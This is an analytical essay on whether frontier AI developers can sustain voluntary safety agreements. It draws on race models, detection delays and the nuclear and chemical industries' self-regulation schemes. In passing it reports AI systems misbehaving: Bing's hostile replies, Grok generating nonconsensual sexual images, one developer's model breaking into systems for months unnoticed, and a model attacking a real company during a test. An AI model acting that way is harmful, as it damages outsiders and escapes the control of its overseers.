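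In September, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for a common rule, and OpenAI withheld a finished model. Both steps count in the companies' favour, though Anthropic's counts for less until the evaluators are working with real access. Either company may also have wanted to impress legislators, who were watching closely.

Companies can sincerely want to protect their industry's reputation without aiming to improve safety. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data on chemical companies and found evidence that they took part in self-regulation more to maintain something that helped the whole industry than to gain a benefit reserved for members. That shared benefit might be safer plants or only better public relations.

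### Bing and Grok

If any embarrassing failure were enough to make rivals want a common standard, the industry should have had several before 2026.

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot began producing hostile and emotional replies. Prakash (2023) describes it claiming to feel betrayed and angry after a user identified themselves as a journalist. Microsoft said long sessions tended to confuse the model and limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. By Microsoft's own figures, quoted by Neowin, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft could make this change overnight, with little disruption and without anyone's help. The first White House commitments came five months later, but tracing them to Bing would be speculative.

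Rivals were much more vocal in July 2025, when xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing any report on its safety testing. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, noted that other laboratories usually published one, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He also criticised Grok's "companion mode" for amplifying emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the failure to publish a report "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices, according to Fortune (2025).

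Barak and Marks were asking xAI to follow an existing custom. They were individual researchers, and their criticism set their employers apart from xAI, which can help protect a company's reputation. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, found that chemical firms which had disclosed more of their environmental record before Bhopal suffered smaller losses after it. A developer that has published its safety tests can likewise point to them when a rival gets into trouble, so it has less need for an industry-wide rule.

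Grok, xAI's chatbot, later let users generate sexual images of many women and children without their consent. This went on for weeks, and CNN (2026) described a global backlash. People were angry at xAI, and none of the industry's main agreements came out of the scandal. Even very serious harm to outsiders does not seem to be enough to produce a common standard if people can attribute it to one company's choices.

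### What was different in July 2026

Hugging Face was also an outside victim, and an awkward one for the industry because other developers relied on it. But given the Grok scandal, this alone probably doesn't explain the response.

The similar failures at Anthropic and Meta probably mattered more. Anthropic at first tried to set itself apart, much as xAI's critics had done a year earlier, but about a month later it admitted that misconfiguration was only part of the explanation. By the end of August, no leading developer could safely assume that its own models would never do the same thing. Investors had marked down a whole class of companies under the same condition after Three Mile Island.

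The remedy also took longer than limiting chat length, because training environments have to be vetted carefully. A developer that slows down loses part of its lead, which gave companies a reason to want relief from competition. Microsoft never had that reason with Bing.

The threat of law had become credible by September because California had enacted two bills and senators were drafting a duty of care for frontier developers. This helps explain why companies called for common rules that month, but it explains much less about why Anthropic decided in July to search its own records.

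## Why might a company still refuse to join, or join and not comply?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia, interpret this exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Such a company can want a common rule and still do better by staying out of it, or by signing it and quietly ignoring it.

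### Five developers and one rule

In a hypothetical example, five developers each decide whether to follow a testing rule. A developer that follows it loses 3 units of value, mostly through delay. It also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 1 unit to each of the five developers, including itself.

| Developers complying | Payoff to each complier | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
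| 5 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five comply, each receives 5 and pays 3, which leaves 2. If one cheats while the other four comply, it receives 4 and pays nothing. A developer gains 2 by cheating, whatever the others do, because it saves 3 and loses only 1. In a single round, then, all five cheat and end up with 0, although they could each have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that is certain the others will comply gains as much by cheating as one that is certain they won't, so distrust doesn't cause the dilemma.

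A penalty makes complying the better choice if the expected fine for cheating is more than 2. If an inspector catches cheating 25% of the time, the fine would have to be more than 8, since at exactly 8 the expected fine is 0.25 × 8 = 2 and the developer is indifferent. If the inspector catches cheating only 5% of the time, the fine would have to be more than 40.

### When the developers meet again

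Frontier developers face this choice with every new model, so each can respond to what the others did last time. Suppose they all comply until they see somebody cheat, then never comply again. Let w be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. At w = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next round is worth 0.9 now.

Always complying is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 4 now and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good when 2/(1 − w) ≥ 4, which means w must be at least 0.5. No fine or inspector is then needed, because a company that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation.

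The weight depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next round that matters. A developer that expects to automate AI research soon, and to pull so far ahead that it no longer needs its rivals' goodwill, puts little weight on what they might do later. Its rivals can work this out, so they have less reason to comply in the meantime. The agreement is therefore weakest near the end of the race, when its members would probably want it most.

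*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, says that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game played once, which would make cooperation harder. But it calls the idea of a definite finishing line speculative. AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and in many markets a company that arrives late does better than the pioneer. Either possibility would make cooperation easier than it would be in a single race with a clear end.

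Ending cooperation for good after a single breach is also harsh. If one developer misreads another's conduct, the agreement collapses by mistake. Askell and colleagues mention forgiveness as a remedy, but forgiveness also weakens the punishment for developers that do cheat.

### Cheating that stays hidden

So far we have assumed that everyone sees a breach as soon as it happens. Now suppose cheating stays hidden for k rounds. A company that cheats collects 4 in each of those rounds before cooperation ends, which is worth 4(1 − wᵏ)/(1 − w) in total. Complying is worth 2/(1 − w), so it is at least as good as cheating when wᵏ ≥ 0.5, which means w must be at least 0.5^(1/k).

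| Rounds before discovery | Lowest weight that sustains compliance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A completely accurate audit can still fail to deter cheating if it is slow. If a round lasts three months, k = 4 describes an auditor who uncovers every breach, but only after a year. A developer that is perfectly patient but sees a 20% chance each quarter that the race will end has a weight of 0.8. This is below the threshold for complying, so it cheats. If the auditor needed only nine months, the threshold would be 0.79 and the same developer would just about comply.

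A year may not be a pessimistic guess. Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its own models, even with full access to its records and no wish to hide anything from itself.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of governments that each choose whether to pause or advance an AI programme, puts more emphasis on what can happen before cheating is discovered. In the study, a country that breaks out before the other discovers its cheating faces no punishment. The possibility of a catastrophe in the meantime weakens deterrence further, because a late discovery then hurts the cheat less. The gain from cooperation also limits what either side will pay for verification. In the five-developer example, no company would pay more than 2 per round, even for perfect inspections.

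How quickly members can respond to a defection can matter more than how firmly an agreement binds them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible international agreements by how large a lead the first country to defect could build. A country that suddenly leaves an agreement that relies on verification gains little, because the others can leave just as suddenly once they detect the defection. The possibility of sudden exits may therefore make such an agreement look less stable than it is.

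Some companies will also break a rule unintentionally. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may not foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety, and that a vague agreement makes it unclear what counts as breaking it. OpenAI's managers had not heard about the message board during the July outage, so a fine would not have changed their decisions then, although it might have given the company a reason to make sure such news reached them.

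### Companies outside the agreement

If only three of the five developers sign, each signatory gives up 3 and receives 3, for a net gain of zero, while the two outsiders each receive 3 without giving up anything. Repeating the game does not make the agreement stable. A member that cheats gains 2 before the agreement collapses, whereas one that complies gains zero in every round, so cheating is the better choice however much the member values future gains.

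Four signatories do better, getting 1 each, but one outsider still makes their agreement more fragile. A member that cheats gets 3 once, so complying is at least as good as cheating only if 1/(1 − w) ≥ 3. This requires a weight w of at least 0.67, compared with 0.5 when everyone joins.

Each developer would most like to be the only outsider, since it would then get 4 and the members only 1. A company that refuses to sign is betting that the rest will go ahead anyway. If they would give up without it, it gets 0 by refusing and 2 by joining, so a company has good reason to join only if it thinks the others need it. If the scheme has no sanctions, companies may also join for the label and skip the duties, as some evidence from the chemical industry suggests.

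The example makes membership look too attractive because it assumes that outsiders never use their freedom to take members' customers. If the single outsider took business worth 1 from each of the four members, the members would be back to breaking even. Pacing agreements are the most exposed to this loss of business.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument about countries in an August 2026 essay. He argued that any policy that slowed the release of American models, even by a month, could seriously damage the country's lead and let foreign models pull ahead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. How much this should worry the members depends on how far behind the outsider is. An outsider two years behind cannot overtake them in a month, but it may be able to catch up during a long slowdown.

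### What the early racing models found

The example leaves out how capable each developer is, and a company may behave differently when it knows a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

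Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. In the model, this is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is happy for anyone to succeed, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the race depends mostly on talent, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

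| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity make matters worse here. Surprisingly, so can knowing how capable each team is. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing has only an average chance of winning to protect, so it has less reason to cut safety. But when talent counts for little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only about itself.

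Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that competition raises the danger, but through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They suggest that consolidation could sometimes help, which conflicts with concerns about a few companies controlling AI.

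In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and never interact again. Information about rivals can push them to take more risk, but they cannot use it to detect cheating or reward restraint. The result is therefore a good reason for caution about publishing rankings of who is ahead, but a much weaker reason for refusing inspections.

### Whether a shared disaster restrains the racers

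A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that continuously adjust their development speed and react to each other. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

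If the risk has the same value, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety, the result depends on two cut-offs:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either one would do better by racing.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing is not.

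With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make slowing down the wrong choice.

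Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. In the middle range, pacing can now survive only if this delay is short enough, and the longest tolerable delay shrinks sharply as the danger falls. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant λ of 0.9, it is about 0.61 units of time. If λ falls to 0.6, it is about 0.09. An embedded evaluator who reported on internal models would shorten the delay, so the case for one is strongest when the danger is real but moderate.

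This fits the worked example better than it fits Armstrong and colleagues' result, because the firms can act on what they learn. But in *Racing to Ruin*, the same two economists found that better information can backfire even when firms can act on it. In that model, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may both stop early or both race. Faster detection can at first remove the possibility that both stop early, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still.

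*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic than *Cooperating against Catastrophe* about shared danger. It concludes that when the winner gains a large advantage, players race however big the catastrophe they all face. Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether waiting can prevent the disaster. A company that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway faces the same risk if it waits, and also loses the prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses lowers the risk, because its rival is behind and needs time to catch up.

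None of this helps if the companies disagree about how dangerous AI is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the true risk. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed warnings about AI and human extinction as unscientific, according to Fladgate. A developer whose leaders agreed with him would place itself below the lower cut-off and refuse a pacing agreement, however quickly the inspectors worked. Calling this free-riding would be unfair, since the company does not believe it benefits from other companies' restraint.

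### Trust, and sanctions for broken promises

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. Let p be the chance, as a company sees it, that the other side will cooperate. The company should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the other side does, and d if neither does. Cooperation becomes more attractive if p rises (trust), a rises (a larger shared gain), b rises (less harm from being let down), c falls (less to gain from cheating) or d falls (a worse outcome if everyone cheats).

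If the other four developers in the worked example act as a single bloc, the values are a = 2, b = −2, c = 4 and d = 0. The left side is then 2 less than the right for every value of p, so trust alone cannot make complying the better choice in a single round. But if full compliance would also persuade legislators to drop a law that would cost each company 3, a rises to 5, and complying is better once the company thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the others will comply. Confidence-building talks between companies are therefore much more useful when full compliance would prevent such a law.

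Sanctions change c and d directly, but somebody has to decide whom to punish. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares punishing every developer that takes risks with punishing only those that had promised not to. It builds on an existing model of a race that takes a certain number of rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers move more slowly and pay a cost that careless ones avoid. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) sets out the payoffs for two developers that share a market in proportion to their speed. If the market is worth 10 per round, safety costs 1 and careless developers are one and a half times as fast, a developer gains 2 by being careless whatever its rival does, before counting accidents.

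When the race is short, punishing all risk-taking can hold back innovation worth the risk. Han and colleagues found that voluntary commitments avoided this and led to good outcomes in every short-race scenario they considered, as long as other companies or an institution punished those who broke them. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes the same result as a large fall in unsafe behaviour without over-regulation.

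This is encouraging for voluntary agreements, but it depends on real sanctions, which most AI promises have lacked. The original race model also assumes that a developer bears the risk of its own accidents, so letting a reckless company stay outside the agreement is fairly harmless. That becomes much more dangerous if the company's agents can break into somebody else's servers.

### Whether safety pays for itself

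In all these models, safety costs a company more than the company gets back. If that assumption is wrong, nobody needs an agreement. Zuckerberg made this case in a post on X on 15 September 2026, after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that users would not want agents that ignored their instructions, and that companies were liable for the harm their systems caused. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Huang also expected market pressure to hold companies to account, and Zuckerberg said he agreed, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

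In the worked example, let v be a complying developer's private benefit from grateful customers, avoided lawsuits and fewer failures of its own. Cheating then gains a developer only 2 − v. If v is 2 or more, every developer complies in a single round without a penalty or an agreement. If v is 1, each developer still cheats in a single round, but cooperation is easier to sustain. The required weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when others see cheating at once, and from 0.84 to 0.71 when it stays hidden for four rounds. Three compliers also gain 1 each instead of breaking even. Zuckerberg's argument can therefore be partly right even if a common standard is still useful.

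Zuckerberg's best evidence was Meta's own conduct. The company had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked its competitors to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). This shows that v was high enough for one company to take at least one precaution that delayed a model, but not that v is high enough for the precautions companies skip, which are the ones a common standard would cover. Punto Informatico also reports that Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a test by Irregular, the contractor behind Anthropic's faulty test environments, so Meta's incentives had not been enough to prevent such an attack.

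Customers can reward only the safety they can see and care about. They notice when an agent ignores their instructions, but are less likely to notice how carefully the developer isolated its test machines. The harm can also fall on outsiders. OpenAI's test could harm Hugging Face whether or not Hugging Face was a customer. Askell and colleagues expected AI companies to underinvest in preventing harm to outsiders for this reason. They also noted that liability is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents.

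Reputation could fill part of the gap. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulated developers and users who learn about misconduct from the media, and found that coverage could make safe development worthwhile for developers. Coverage failed to do so when the information was unreliable, or when safety or access to the media was too expensive. Publishing test results and incident reports would therefore strengthen Zuckerberg's argument, and a company that trusts the market has a reason to support disclosure rules even if it rejects a slowdown.

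*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases several risks to the racer itself, that its rewards may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. On this view, companies that see a prisoner's dilemma have misjudged the payoffs, and a company that corrected the mistake would slow down out of self-interest. But the argument won't change what a company does unless the company accepts it, and rivals also have to believe that the company has accepted it.

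Zuckerberg said that Meta had committed to using most of its computing power for products that serve people, not for "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself, and that other laboratories could make the same commitment. He was in effect proposing a common norm, but outsiders could check compliance only if they could see how each company divides its computing power.

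## What happened when other industries tried this after an accident?

American nuclear utilities, chemical companies and offshore oil companies each set up a common safety scheme after a disaster. Each had to deal with members that might cheat and companies that might not join. Stockbrokers have an older scheme, which grew out of market abuses exposed after the crash of 1929.

| | Nuclear power: INPO | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Offshore oil: Center for Offshore Safety | Securities: FINRA |
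|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Market abuses of the 1920s and 1930s |
| Members | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Members of the main chemical trade association | Companies that choose to join | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public, by law |
| Inspection | Long site visits and continuous monitoring | Self-assessment at first, outside certification from 2005 | Audits of safety-management systems | Examinations by FINRA's own staff |
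| Sanction | A bad rating, which insurers can see | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | No power to stop a company drilling | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
| Government backing | A federal regulator that can close plants | Ordinary environmental and workplace law | Separate federal regulation of drilling | A federal agency that approves its rules and reviews its penalties |
| Measured result | Better performance, but no comparison group | No fall in pollution, possibly fewer accidents early on | No clear estimate | No comparison group |

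### Nuclear power

After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, an industry committee proposed that the utilities create an institute to deal with problems in how they ran their plants, according to an early account from the National Academies. A panel appointed by President Carter also recommended one, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

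Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that membership in the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The utilities believed that one accident anywhere could ruin all of them. Rees named his 1994 study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, after that idea and described the result as a surprising success for self-regulation.

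In 2011 INPO was inspecting each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months, and each inspection took five or six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The teams, which include people from other plants, watch staff at work, write up weaknesses and check whether the plant has fixed earlier ones. Between visits, INPO follows each plant's performance data. INPO executive Jeff Place says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that a utility can use this data to compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

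At the end of an inspection, the team meets the utility's chief executive. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating and discusses it with the chief executive in private. Because the public does not see the rating, it works mainly by embarrassing the chief executive, who has the authority to fix the plant. The rating can also affect the utility's insurance. In the 1980s a nuclear insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, would cover at least one utility only if INPO sent it every evaluation report. Insurers still refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

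INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, depend on each other. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but he had a reason to praise it because he was defending a plan to cut the NRC's own inspections.

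### What happened at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and a central case in Rees's book, was a test of what INPO could do with a company that would not listen. INPO's letters about the plant are public because Austin, a senior executive at the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, forwarded them to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". The managers were defensive. Pate sent more letters and met the company's two top executives privately, and in late 1986 the rating rose to a 4. The NRC was giving similar warnings, and its chairman also met the chief executive.

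In late 1986 the Philadelphia Electric Company put six General Electric engineers on shifts at its nuclear plant to make the operators more professional. The operators resented the engineers and kept one away from the controls. The engineers told management what they had seen, without result, and then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

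The company then interviewed its staff and contractors, who described operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep. INPO asked to see the interview records, and the company at first refused. In September 1987 the plant got another 5. The following January, Pate wrote to the company's board that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that senior management was at fault. He asked the company to pass his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

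The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

INPO had seen serious trouble more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the company fix it. The plant closed because people inside it spoke to an agency with the power to close it. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown its assessments to the NRC, and that one disclosure led to an inspection and a shutdown. They do not name the plant. At Peach Bottom, Pate's letter reached the NRC ten months after the shutdown order, so it could not have prompted the order.

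The General Electric engineers are probably the closest thing in these industries to the embedded evaluators that AI developers have promised. They had daily access but still needed somewhere else to take their findings. Pate thought the engineers' presence had probably worsened the operators' behaviour, and he warned the company against adding more layers of outside oversight, which could weaken the authority of its own managers.

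### How much credit INPO deserves

The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. That is encouraging, but such accidents are rare anyway, and the regulator also changed its own practices after the accident. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members.

Camacho describes 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects on ordinary performance and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Rees carried out well over a hundred interviews and saw INPO as a powerful force for change. This evidence supports the view that INPO helped, but we can't tell from it how much.

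INPO also had an easier job than an AI standards body would have. Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so utilities had a commercial reason to do much of what INPO asked. King and Lenox note that INPO had few members and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that shares a better maintenance routine does not usually lose customers to the plant that copies it. King and Lenox also repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

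### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

Nash observes that trade associations tend to write environmental codes when citizens and governments do not trust the industry to control itself. That was true of the chemical industry after Bhopal. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. Most American chemical companies stayed out of the scheme, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

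The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but let them set their own targets. King and Lenox note that a company could have met the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short during the first decade.

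King and Lenox studied data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The association had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and its members owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers used what companies reported to the government about their releases of 246 toxic chemicals, and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

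They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally release:

expected emissions = α + β₁s + β₂s²

where s is the number of employees and the other terms vary by sector and year. A facility's score is its actual emissions minus this figure, on a standardised scale. A score above zero means that the facility is dirtier than its size and products would suggest.

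Members had worse scores than non-members and improved them more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before.

Members' slower improvement is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. But that method relies mainly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it might miss a real effect. It is safer to say that they found no sign that membership helped.

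### Did the code attract the worst companies?

Many people cite King and Lenox's study as evidence of adverse selection, which occurs when a scheme without sanctions attracts companies that care more about having its label than about meeting its requirements. The study did find that dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Such companies have more to gain from a respectable label that protects them when something goes wrong.

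The timing makes this explanation less convincing. The association made its existing members adopt the programme in 1989, so the first participants had joined before the label existed. If dirty companies had wanted the label, we would expect them to have joined over the next few years. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join or that clean ones left in large numbers. Companies that joined later looked much like those already in the programme.

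Members may also have seemed dirtier than they were. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, or made more product per employee. Larger companies, companies more focused on chemicals and companies with well-known names were also more likely to belong. The study is good evidence that poor performers can remain in a scheme without sanctions, but only weak evidence that such a scheme attracts them.

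### More pollution but perhaps fewer accidents

Comparing members with non-members can mislead if companies join for reasons connected with their pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but should not affect a plant's pollution in any other way. In the paper's example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That makes membership cheaper for the whole company, including a Dow plant in Louisiana, but does not in itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. Researchers can therefore use the pressure in New Jersey to estimate how membership affects pollution in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

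Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this would cancel roughly four years of progress. The exact figure deserves some caution. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no average reduction and, in several calculations, a rise of 7% to 9% in air pollution.

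The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

This estimate is less reliable than it looks. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The estimated benefit comes from a model in which members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The model also puts members' rate without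 the programme at 6.70 for accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of related safety rules. Those are a subset of all accidents, so their rate can't exceed the total, and at least one of the figures must be substantially wrong.

A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimated reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The economists estimate that even this reduction would avoid about $180 million in losses a year.

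Responsible Care could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. A manager can prevent some accidents by focusing more on safety, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. The company also saves on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and some of the pollutants were unregulated, so the company might gain little from it. Chief executives had to sign safety reports and answer to other chief executives at regional meetings, which could have been enough to make them focus on safety but not to make them rebuild a plant. If this is right, a voluntary AI standard will be most effective at getting developers to take precautions they already have some reason to take, and much less effective at getting them to accept an expensive delay.

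### What outside certification changed

In 1996 the association began sending industry peers to review members' systems, but these reviews were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. Campaigners tested members' openness by telephoning facilities to ask about policies that the programme required them to make public. In 1998 only 25% of the facilities were willing and able to answer, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

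In the student newspaper Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the pollution findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. The association approved outside certification for its whole programme that year, required it from 2005, and made members renew it every three years.

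Two studies compared how members and non-members changed after this reform. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. The published emissions study does not support the claim that certification reduced pollution, although an earlier draft is sometimes cited for it.

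The 2014 paper by Li and colleagues also found no significant reduction in accidents from membership as a whole between 1995 and 2010. Perhaps the programme helped only in its early years, or perhaps other companies caught up. Either way, certification may have had little left to add to safety.

That explanation doesn't work for pollution, where members had plenty of room to improve. A more likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have a well-documented procedure for reducing waste and still reduce very little. AI developers that have agreed to hire auditors could have the same problem, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a process for testing its models without finding out whether the models are safe. King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation might need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Certification brought in outsiders,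 but they apparently lacked either enough information about results or enough power to punish bad ones.

### Offshore oil: an inspector inside the lobby group

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in April 2010, President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. In its report, the commission asked whether oil companies could create a self-policing body like the nuclear industry's INPO to supplement government oversight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, had already said that any such body would add to strong federal regulation.

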